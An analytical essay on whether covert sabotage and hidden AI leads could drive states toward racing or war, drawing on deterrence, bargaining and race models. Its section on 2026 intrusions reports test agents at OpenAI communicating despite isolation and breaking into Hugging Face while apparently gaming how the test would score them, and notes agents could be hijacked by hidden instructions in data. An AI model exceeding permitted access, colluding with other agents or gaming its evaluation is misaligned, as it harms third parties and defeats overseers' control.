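Wildeford and Delaney describe the same difficulty in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* and call it salami slicing. A company can hand over its research to AI a little at a time, with no step large enough to justify an attack, whereas a nuclear launch is a single event. The disagreement between METR and Anthropic over Anthropic's own early-warning threshold supports this argument.

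The plan's supporters expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, which would make it easier to detect the violations that would trigger sabotage. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can credibly threaten to punish violations only if it can detect them, and it needs the inspections to do so. The state could threaten something else, such as an attack on ordinary industry, but that would be a kind of blackmail with no clear precedent.

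Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need an exact threshold. They say nobody has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never specified which attacks would bring a nuclear response. Courts likewise enforce vague standards such as "reasonable" behaviour. States could begin with a general warning and make it more precise through regular talks.

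The power grid is a weak comparison, however, because both governments would know that a blackout had happened, even if one might be unsure how the other would respond. With a recursion, they could disagree about whether anything had happened. The grid's record is also weak evidence on whether vague threats prevent preparation, since Volt Typhoon has been inside American utilities for years.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is largely true, and it is an answer to critics who write as though abandoning MAIM would remove the danger. But a government that has already prepared sabotage and promised to carry it out can act on a false alarm faster than one that has not.

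### Illustration: how often an alarm would be right

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an intelligence agency watches twelve foreign AI projects. In a given year, it would detect nine out of ten real attempts at a recursion, but would also raise an alarm at one in ten ordinary projects. If all twelve are ordinary and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72 per cent.

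Suppose instead that one project in twenty is a real attempt. When the alarm sounds, the probability that it is right is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

so about two alarms in three would point to an ordinary project.

A government might sabotage the project anyway. Let *L* be the harm of leaving a real attempt alone, and *C* the harm of sabotaging an ordinary project. If sabotage always works, sabotaging a project after an alarm is better on average when *L* is more than about 2.1 times *C*. Leaders who think a rival's superintelligence would end their country's independence will put *L* far higher than that. If they put it above 19 times *C*, they would do better on average to sabotage a project without checking it first.

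Arnold makes the same point without numbers. He says the consequences of missing a real threat become "existential", which pushes a frightened state to act on weak evidence. Better spying would reduce false alarms, but leaders who believed the stakes were this high might not wait for it.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Abecassis doubts that covert sabotage would do much more than cause delay. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, and if somebody corrupted it, they could resume from an earlier saved copy. He estimates that even Stuxnet affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and its target, Natanz, was a single plant, whereas AI chips are spread over many sites under different operators. In exercises he has taken part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both projects continued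 at a slower pace.

A delay may not deter a state that expects an enormous prize. If success is worth 100 times what the project costs, the attempt is worth making when it has more than a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, so sabotage would have to work at least 99 times in 100 to discourage it. If sabotage worked only nine times in ten, the saboteur would also need to threaten a punishment of about ten times the project's cost each time the project failed. This is why Abecassis thinks MAIM would shift from disrupting the project to threatening other targets, which he considers much more dangerous.

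Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for RAND, object that a state loses its programme whether it gives in or a rival destroys it, so it has little to lose by trying. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the plan can be useful even against a state determined to try. Early, limited sabotage would show that state how seriously its rivals took the matter. Threats tied to the riskiest methods might steer it towards safer ones, and protecting its project would divert money from research.

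They also say that MAIM does not depend on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage, because fear of failure is enough. This fits badly with their idea that sabotage can send a message. A company whose training run collapses may blame a faulty chip or its own programmers. If it suspects sabotage but doesn't know who did it, it cannot tell which government it has offended or what that government wants. To send a message, the saboteur would have to reveal itself and risk retaliation.

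Wildeford and Delaney think this risk could deter the saboteur. American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on a data centre would be even more provocative, so Chinese leaders might prefer to let the United States get ahead. Most governments also regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war, so a state that struck first would look like the aggressor. Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive".

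Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as self-defence against the bid for dominance, which they see as the aggression. They expect opinion to change as officials understand the stakes, and remark that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. The history of hacking suggests that states might tolerate covert sabotage, since no government has yet answered another state's cyberattack with armed force. But if victims repair the damage and carry on, as they usually have, the sabotage will not have deterred them.

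### When locking the door looks hostile

Good network security used to be the closest thing in cyberspace to the bars on a householder's windows, Jervis's example of a defense that threatens nobody. Under MAIM, it could frighten a rival that relies on being able to spy on AI projects and, if necessary, sabotage them. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival hardens its AI projects while refusing to negotiate or allow inspections, a state will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions".

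That inference seems unreliable. An AI company has to guard its weights against criminals and competitors whatever its government intends, and it may refuse inspections to protect trade secrets. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that the acceptable range is narrow, because security would have to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists and other private groups but weak enough for foreign governments to observe and sabotage the project. A defence that stops a skilled criminal gang may also stop a mediocre intelligence agency.

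The range could also disappear. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers what would happen if frontier AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, perhaps because AI had improved their defences. MAIM would then rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, without the lower rungs of the escalation ladder that are supposed to give both sides time to reconsider.

Some of the plan's critics would make AI projects harder to damage instead. Mueller, one of the RAND commentators, has since co-written *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which proposes to deter conflict by making the whole AI industry more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. The choice depends partly on whether an AI lead could become large enough to be decisive.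 If it could not, resilience protects both sides with little downside for either. If it might, each side would fear what the other was building behind its better defences.

### Intrusions that no state ordered

In 2026, AI agents entered outside systems without any government having sent them, so victims of an intrusion had to consider that it might not be the work of a state. The largest case began with a test of hacking skills at OpenAI. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

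Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI itself did not discover until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible.

Other disclosures took longer. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic revealed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. The Associated Press reported in late September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites over the summer. That year, American companies' agents also entered a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

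Politicians in Washington treated the Hugging Face case as a question about a company's conduct. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI. By then, they knew who owned the agents and had no reason to think that a hostile state was behind them. A Chinese ministry that found an American company's agent in its network might suspect a hostile state on the same evidence, especially in the days before the company worked out what had happened. A way for governments to report such incidents directly to each other would help, provided that the company knew it had something to report.

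Kollars raised this problem before AI agents existed. In Nye and colleagues' roundtable, she argues that the usual security dilemma involves uncertainty about a state's intentions and how well its weapons work, but that hacking adds uncertainty about how closely the attacker is connected to a state. One of her examples is Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who found the way to stop WannaCry. Within months the FBI arrested him on charges of writing software to rob bank customers, though he worked for no government in either case.

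She also describes the October 2016 attack on Dyn, a company that directs internet traffic. The attackers used tens of thousands of hijacked household devices, such as cameras and DVD players, and disrupted service for thousands of companies in Europe and the United States. The journalist Brian Krebs traced the software behind the attack to a feud over customers who play the video game Minecraft. The OpenAI agents' behavior had an equally odd explanation. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to work out how the test would score them.

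Kollars thinks such uncertainty could make a victim more restrained, because it will hesitate to punish a state that may only have benefited from someone else's attack. A hostile state could exploit that hesitation by falsely denying its part in an operation. AI agents make both the hesitation and the false denials more likely. Since the incidents of 2026, a state can more plausibly claim that its model malfunctioned during a test, because such claims are sometimes true.

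Buchanan was less worried about private hackers than about states, which could do things that individuals could not. In 2015, for instance, China used its national internet filter to attack GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Victims could therefore treat an attack's scale or skill as some evidence that a state was involved. That inference is weaker now that a company's AI agents have carried out a large, coordinated attack by themselves.

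Lohn expects agents to make proxies easier to use. A state could place agents around the world that have few features linking them to their makers. It could also take over somebody else's agent by hiding instructions in data the agent is likely to read. A victim might then correctly identify the company that built the agent and still blame the wrong country. Investigators would still have some of their usual evidence, such as who owned the computers behind the attack and who stood to gain from it, and AI could help them search it faster.

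He also suggests that AI could make an intruder's purpose easier to discover. If the victim captures an AI agent that makes its own decisions, the victim might question it or test how it reacts in different situations. If the agent tries to shut down equipment whenever it gets the chance, that would be good evidence that it was sent for sabotage.

Lohn argues that if the attackers can update the agent quickly, its behaviour today does not reveal what they will tell it to do tomorrow. He thinks testing a captured agent would be more useful for working out what it had been doing than for judging what it will do next. The victim also may not be able to capture the whole agent. A capable model needs a lot of computing power and would be hard to hide on the victim's machines, so the part that makes the decisions may run on a distant server.

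METR's work on the Hugging Face attack gives some support to Lohn's idea, because investigators learned what the agents were trying to do by studying their behaviour and reasoning. But the agents' owner was cooperating with the investigators. A foreign government would have to ask the company for its records, and if it already suspected the company of working for a rival state, it would have little reason to believe the records were complete.

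## How a hidden AI lead could lead to racing or war

States have hacked each other for about thirty years without going to war over it. That record is a good guide to AI only if the reasons they avoided war would still apply when a government suspects that its rival is secretly far ahead.

### Whether the restraint over hacking would carry over

Most hacking has done limited damage that the victim could repair. A government that loses some files or a few hours of electricity can wait to see what its rival does next. A rival's lead in AI does no damage at first, but a government fears that the rival might later be able to dictate terms, when it would be too late to resist. If officials believe that moment is coming, they will see waiting as riskier than acting, but they can be as patient as they have been about hacking if they expect to catch up within months.

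Secrecy has also made it easier for leaders to let an intrusion pass, so the victim can clean its network without retaliating. The same would be true of covert spying on an AI company. But cleaning a network does not remove a rival's AI lead. The rival keeps its model and goes on improving it, and its companies may boast about it to customers.

Governments are used to espionage and would probably tolerate a good deal of it against AI companies, but they have no similar customs for responding to a rival's training runs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They think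 a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what "AI stability" would mean. Until then, officials who learn of a rival's unreleased model have little basis for judging whether it is routine or a provocation.

The most important difference between hacking and AI is what each side thinks it could win. Hacking has rarely won even a political concession. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's view of AI: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Katzke and Futerman (2024) explain in *The Manhattan Trap* that for this to be literally true, superintelligence would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could keep up with a gradual one, and stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating. AI that spread slowly through the economy, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, would probably leave the great powers roughly level.

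Governments would probably show restraint in most AI competition, even when a rival stole from them or gained a modest lead. Restraint would be weakest if leaders believed a rival was about to gain a sudden and permanent advantage. Nuclear weapons would still discourage them from fighting, unless they thought AI could neutralise those too. Leaders would have to judge both possibilities from their own estimates, which could differ widely between governments with different information.

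### When two estimates leave no room for a deal

War harms the winner as well as the loser, so two governments that could foresee the result would do better to agree to it without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why governments sometimes fail to reach such an agreement.

In Fearon's model, states A and B disagree over something they can divide, such as territory, worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, and the winner takes everything. War costs A *c*ᴬ and B *c*ᴮ. Fighting is worth *p* − *c*ᴬ to A on average, so A will accept any larger share. It is worth 1 − *p* − *c*ᴮ to B, so B will let A have anything up to *p* + *c*ᴮ. If both sides have the same estimate of *p*, there is always a range of deals that both prefer to war, and its width is *c*ᴬ + *c*ᴮ. In Fearon's example, two people must divide $100 and could fight over it at even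 odds, at a cost of $20 each. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

The range can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win. The following numbers are invented.

| | A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Cost to A | Cost to B | Least A will accept | Most B will concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Estimates far apart** | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
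| **Estimates close** | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| **Far apart, but war is ruinous** | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| **A thinks it can disarm B** | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

In the first row, A demands at least 0.6 and B offers at most 0.5, so no settlement exists, although each side's position is reasonable given what it believes. In the second row, they can settle on anything between 0.45 and 0.6. A deal is impossible when the gap between the two estimates is larger than the combined cost of war. Nuclear weapons therefore make a deal easier by raising that cost. In the third row, the sides disagree widely about who would win, but war would be so destructive that they still have plenty of room to settle.

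A hidden AI lead could upset this by making the two sides' estimates diverge, because A has tested its best model and B has not. It could also persuade A that it would lose little in a war. In the last row, the only change is that A thinks its AI could find and destroy B's missiles before B could launch them, and no deal is left that both sides would accept. This can happen even if A is wrong. B, which trusts its missiles, would see A's demand as absurd.

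Rendall and colleagues also worry that both sides could enter a war expecting to win. They add that one side might be overconfident because hackers have already compromised its forces without its knowledge, a problem it could not discover by studying its rival.

Fearon does not think disagreement alone can explain a war, since the two sides could compare what they know and reconcile their estimates. They may fail to do so because each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. A state that looks strong gets a better deal, so its rival discounts its claims of strength. Even if A really does have an excellent model, B has reason to doubt it, because B has heard the same claim from states that did not have one.

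A state sometimes prefers to look weak, and one of Fearon's historical cases is the Russo-Japanese War, which began in 1904. Many Russians had a very low opinion of the Japanese army, and Fearon quotes the historian Ian Nish, who thinks Japan's deliberate secrecy may have been one reason. The British, who had recently become Japan's allies, had a better idea of what it could do. Japan's leaders were not especially confident of winning, but the Russians still underestimated them and lost the war.

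Fearon's other explanation for war is that a state may be unable to bind itself to a deal. Suppose that A and B are evenly matched today, that war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, and that B expects A to have superintelligence in a year, when A's chance of winning a war will rise to 0.95. Fighting now is worth 0.4 to each side, so A would willingly promise B 0.4 permanently and keep 0.6. But in a year, fighting will be worth 0.85 to A, so A will accept nothing less and B will get at most 0.15. If B cares mainly about the years after that, it has a reason to attack now. This can happen without secrecy, since both sides could know exactly what was coming.

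B has a reason to attack now only if its losses from war would be fairly small. If fighting reduced each side's payoff by 0.5, attacking now would be worth nothing to B, and it would do at least as well by waiting.

### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

Two states that avoid war could still cause a catastrophe by rushing. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) argues that the picture of two states dividing a pie fits such a race badly, because the winner may gain a huge advantage all at once and the technology itself may cause a disaster that hurts everybody. One of its examples is the Manhattan Project. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues showed that this was improbable, but some still worried until the first test. The Americans pressed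 on partly because they did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

One might expect better information about a rival to calm such a race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, found that it could do the opposite. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

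- Each team has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ. The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* measures enmity. When it is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

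Each team picks the level of safety that serves it best, given what the others are doing. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Three teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2** | 33% | 50% | 53% |
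| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 2** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5** | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, two completely ignorant teams take no risks, and each has an even chance of winning. If one team cut its safety by 0.01, it would raise its chance of winning by half a percentage point. But it would also add one percentage point of risk in the half of cases it would have won anyway, so it would gain nothing.

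Once teams know their own capability, the weak ones cut back on safety because they have little chance of winning otherwise. With two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 2, a team's best level of safety is half its capability. If one team has a capability of 1.6 and the other has 1.3, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.8 and wins, with a 20 per cent chance of disaster.

If the teams can see each other's capability, the stronger team knows that its rival could score 1.3 by dropping all its precautions. To stay ahead, the stronger team must cut its own safety level to 0.3, which raises the chance of disaster to 70 per cent. If the weaker team's capability were 0.4 instead of 1.3, the stronger team would know that it could take every precaution and still stay ahead. Knowing a rival's capability therefore lowers the risk when the gap is wide and raises it when the gap is narrow. With these numbers,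 narrow gaps are common enough that this knowledge raises the risk on average.

The exception is the last row of the table, where cutting corners matters a great deal and the teams dislike each other less. There, the teams are safer knowing everyone's capability than only their own. The first and third rows differ only in enmity, and halving it nearly halves the risk in two of the columns. A government that wants a safer race may therefore achieve more by becoming less hostile than by changing how much its rival knows.

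In this model the team with the best score always wins, which is not how research works. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part. If the two scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state that is ahead by 0.3 wins about 57 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 86 per cent if *m* is 6, and more than 99 per cent if *m* is 20. Armstrong and colleagues' version is the extreme case, in which any lead is enough.

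Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety greatly improves a state's chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether information helps. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, it is safer for the states to know each other's capability if decisiveness (*m*) is below about 6, and safer for them not to know if it is higher. When a race is less decisive, luck matters more, so two well-matched states have less to gain from cutting corners. They become careful again quickly if each can see the other's capability, but change their behaviour less if they have to guess.

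They illustrate this with four cases from the Cold War:

- **Missiles (wide gap, hidden).** Nikita Khrushchev claimed in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Americans who believed in the missile gap built in a hurry, and by 1961 they had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's 4.
- **Nuclear weapons under the non-proliferation treaty (wide gap, known).** Most states without the bomb know they are far behind, so they do not try to catch up.
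- **Satellites (narrow gap, known).** After the launch of Sputnik, the United States sped up its own programme and put a satellite in orbit four months later.
- **South Africa's nuclear weapons (narrow gap, hidden).** South Africa built its first weapon in 1979 and had five more by 1990. It kept quiet about them, and no race followed.

The missile case fits the model best and is a good argument against bluffing. South Africa is a weaker case because its neighbours had no nuclear programmes to speed up. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose the cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it.

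The danger of a hidden AI lead depends largely on how decisive governments think the race is, and that belief can change quickly. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the Americans and British knew roughly what a bomb required, and they cared much more about building one first. A government that came to believe in an intelligence recursion, in which a few months' lead grows by itself, might change in a similar way. It would then be most alarmed to learn that its rival was level with it.

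A wide gap can also be dangerous, because a desperate state may gamble. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the weaker state is not very capable, the weaker state avoids using a risky technology until it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues, summarising an earlier version of this work, write that a wider gap makes the race riskier when hostility is high.

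These models are too simple to quantify the danger from AI. They assume, for example, that each increase in safety reduces speed by the same amount, and nobody knows the values of µ or *m*. But they give reason to doubt that governments would behave more safely if they knew more about each other.

### Whether a rival would attack first

Katzke and Futerman address Americans who want to race. Supporters of a race assume that the first state with superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, and that other governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both points for the sake of argument and ask how China or Russia would respond to an American project. Like Hendrycks and his co-authors, they expect rivals to try to stop it before it is finished. No rival would want an all-out nuclear war, but one might gamble that it could destroy data centres and chip factories in a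 limited attack without starting one. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the states that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

They see three ways in which the United States could race without a serious risk of such a war, and doubt all of them. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence meant, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. The United States might keep the project secret, but rivals could track its electricity use, its supplies and the movements of researchers. Or its rivals might decide not to attack because they thought they could win the race. But the race would then have to be very close, so the United States would not have the comfortable lead that is supposed to give it time for safety work.

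A large AI project would be hard to hide, but its progress might be easier to conceal. Even METR, with Anthropic's cooperation, could give only a wide range for the company's pace. A rival could easily know that a project existed without knowing whether it was a month or ten years from success. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Bas and Coe in which a strong state's estimate of when a rival will finish its weapons predicts preventive war better than the fact that the rival is arming. If that applies to AI, a report that superintelligence is three months away, whether or not it is true, is more dangerous than vague fears about superintelligence.

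Rendall and colleagues find good reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and politicians may dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack might not stop a project for long. Missiles could destroy data centres, but the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. They cite Burdette and Demelash's 2025 RAND paper on preventive attack for this last point.

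Fearon has since applied his scepticism to AI. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* (2025) that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. He also asks how anyone can usefully define something we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat may be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is logically sound, but it does not show that any particular fear is likely to come true. Their more practical reply is that a government might shoot early in a crisis because it feared for its missiles, even if the missiles were safe. The last row of the table of bargaining positions similarly requires only that A believes it can disarm B.

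They also think that leaders might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent a decisive shift in power, as the Americans did during the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders would be most likely to do this if a rival's AI were obviously improving itself explosively. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war between China and the United States.

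Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the evidence on whether arms races lead to war as mixed. A 1997 study found that most arms races were associated with a higher chance of conflict, but that those involving nuclear weapons were not. An attack on AI projects therefore seems unlikely while progress looks gradual and both sides trust their nuclear forces. The risk would rise sharply if either condition failed, and a government could believe one had failed before it actually did.

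A state that is careful about its survival might still race. Katzke and Futerman imagine American officials who are 90 per cent sure they could control a superintelligence, which leaves a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. The officials also see a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they do not, and they regard that as equally bad, so they build it. If they could be confident that China would hold back too, they would have no reason to build one.

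Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a "trust dilemma", the same kind of problem as Jervis's stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. If a state got 9 for racing alone instead of 2, it should hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. If it got more than 10, it should race whatever its rival did. Governments that are confident they could control a superintelligence would value racing alone highly, so Katzke and Futerman's case for restraint is much weaker for them.

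Sarah Kreps, who co-wrote the survey on retaliation for cyberattacks, is more hopeful. In *Racing Toward Clarity* (2025) she argues that developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) faster could make relations between the great powers more stable. AGI means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the best people. Rendall and colleagues cite her essay for the possibility that AGI would be less prone than people to the errors and emotions that lead to war by misjudgement.

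In Fearon's model, speed might also help because the longer two governments remain unsure who is ahead, the more chances they have to enter a crisis with incompatible estimates. A quick result would end that uncertainty, but first there would be a moment when the losing side could see the result coming and still act to prevent it. And if the result were a near tie in a race that both believed to be decisive, Emery-Xu and colleagues' model predicts that knowing where they stood would make them more reckless. Kreps's argument is most convincing if AI turns out to matter less for war than people fear, because governments would then learn sooner that they had little to fight about.

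### What Washington and Beijing seem to believe

American politicians often talk as if an AI race were under way. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Trump has said that the United States is "leading China, and all others". But American policy has been less consistent. The government has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports, and it lets Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Allowing these sales suggests that the government is not sure the race will decide its survival.

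Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, though this may be changing. They cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance comes "almost entirely" from people and organisations associated with the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit if officials fear China and relax regulation. Rendall and colleagues compare these companies to earlier interest groups that exaggerated foreign threats.

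Hatz finds that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI has so many civilian uses. China can spend heavily on AI to make its factories more productive without any plan for superintelligence. But American officials who see only the spending could assume that China is pursuing superintelligence and speed up their own efforts, and Rendall and colleagues fear that China would then feel compelled to race. This would be the kind of spiral Jervis described, and much of the initial alarm would come from companies that profit from it.

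Public statements are poor evidence of what either government privately believes. A president who says his country is ahead may want to deter a rival or reassure voters, and a government that plans to catch up has reason to appear unconcerned. American intelligence agencies also have a weak record of assessing Chinese AI, as their surprise at DeepSeek's model showed.

When American companies keep models from the public, China has a harder time judging American strength. A Chinese official who could not test Mythos Preview would have to decide how much to believe of Anthropic's account of the model's hacking skills. An official who believed it might conclude that the United States could soon break into Chinese military networks at will, and that China should act quickly. An official who dismissed it as advertising would keep a low estimate of American strength, while officials in Washington,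 who could ask Anthropic for a demonstration, raised theirs. The two governments could then enter a crisis over Taiwan with estimates as far apart as 0.7 and 0.4.

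## What can reduce suspicion when capabilities stay hidden

Two governments could bring their estimates closer together by showing each other their capabilities, but disclosure can make a state lose an exploit or a company lose part of its lead. Most proposals are therefore ways to reassure a rival without revealing everything. Governments have tried several of them to reduce suspicion over hacking, mostly with modest results.

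### What Buchanan proposed

Buchanan suggests ways to ease the cybersecurity dilemma but does not claim to solve it. He wants governments to improve their basic defences, build trust with particular rivals, and make gestures that require them to give something up.

Basic defences, such as installing updates promptly and watching networks for unusual activity, threaten nobody. They also keep out less skilled intruders, which leaves investigators with fewer ambiguous cases. If American administrators had fixed the flaw exploited in Solar Sunrise when they learned of it, the teenagers responsible would have needed another way in, and officials might never have suspected Iraq.

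Two governments can build trust by talking regularly and making narrow promises, such as to stay out of each other's nuclear command systems. They can do this without waiting for other countries to agree. But neither can easily check that the other has kept such a promise, because a skilled intruder leaves few traces.

A costly signal is one that a hostile state would have to sacrifice too much to fake. Buchanan's example is a government telling a software maker about a zero-day it has found, which gives up an exploit to make everyone safer, including its rivals. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 per cent of the vulnerabilities that went through its internal review, but a rival could not see the other 9 per cent or judge how useful they were. If an agency finds a hundred flaws and needs only nine, it loses little by disclosing the rest, even if it plans to attack. Disclosure is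 therefore a fairly weak signal of peaceful intent.

Restraint is also hard to recognise because, as Buchanan points out, cyberspace lacks an agreed status quo. An army that crosses a border has plainly changed the status quo, but there is no equivalent line for hackers to cross. A state can reassure a rival by holding back only if the two first have some agreement on what counts as restraint.

### What the agreements on hacking achieved

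In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. The agreement did not cover spying for military or political purposes.

Chinese intrusions did fall, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China, and counted about 60 successful break-ins a month in early 2013 and fewer than ten by May 2016. FireEye thought that Xi's reorganisation of the military, public exposure and American pressure had all contributed. The company could count only the intrusions it saw, so some of the fall may also reflect hackers getting better at hiding.

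The thefts later resumed, according to American officials. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the NSA said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later prosecutors charged two Chinese men over a long hacking campaign against technology companies. By then the two countries were fighting a trade war.

Whether a theft broke the agreement depended on its motive, which investigators can seldom establish. Stolen plans for a jet engine, for example, could help an air force or an aircraft maker. The words "knowingly support" also let a government deny responsibility by claiming ignorance. Nye and colleagues mention Chinese hackers who worked for the army during the day and for themselves in the evening, and Beijing could deny knowing about the evening work. Even so, the agreement may have changed behaviour for a year or two without requiring either side to reveal its capabilities.

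In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on ways to communicate about cyber incidents, including a telephone line between senior officials and an existing channel for nuclear warnings. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used the nuclear channel to warn Moscow against interfering further in the presidential election. The White House later said it had seen no increase in hostile hacking on election day. Moscow may have heeded the warning, or may have planned nothing more. The channel let Washington deliver its message quickly, but gave it no way to make Russia admit what it had done.

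In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms. Under one of them, states should not damage critical infrastructure that serves the public. The General Assembly endorsed the experts' report that December, the same month that Sandworm cut off electricity in western Ukraine.

Russia denied responsibility for the power cut, and the norms provided no inspectors to check its denial. They also barely addressed prepositioning. An intruder who stays in a water company's network without damaging anything has not clearly broken the rule on infrastructure, so Volt Typhoon could spend years there without breaking the one rule that most governments had accepted.

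### Why inspectors would learn too much

Inspectors need to see enough to detect cheating, but what they see could also help their own side in a war. According to Daley, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this trade-off to explain why arms control is so rare. The trade-off is most severe when a state cannot monitor its rival from a distance and has to send inspectors into buildings where forbidden and permitted work happen together.

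Vaynman's work with Tristan Volpe helps explain why inspections are harder to arrange for some technologies than for others. The difficulty depends on how easily an inspector can tell a military use from a civilian one, and on how closely the two are mixed. A missile silo is plainly military, but biotechnology's military and civilian uses are closely mixed and hard to tell apart, and the plant around the equipment may be full of trade secrets. The treaty banning biological weapons still has no permanent international inspection system. Daley adds that ordinary politics, including disputes over export controls, helped defeat the attempt to create one.

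A small model with invented numbers shows how these difficulties combine. Let *a* be the share of a site that inspectors can examine, between 0 and 1. A cheater gains 30 if it escapes detection and loses 20 if inspectors catch it, so cheating has no expected gain once the chance of detection reaches 0.6. The agreement is worth 10 to the host.

The chance of detection is *a* if weapons are easy to recognise and 0.75*a* if they resemble civilian equipment. The harm to the host from secrets exposed during inspection is 12*a* at a separate site and 20*a* at a mixed one.

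| | Least access that deters cheating | Most access the host will accept |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to recognise, separate site** | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| **Hard to recognise, separate site** | 0.80 | 0.83 |
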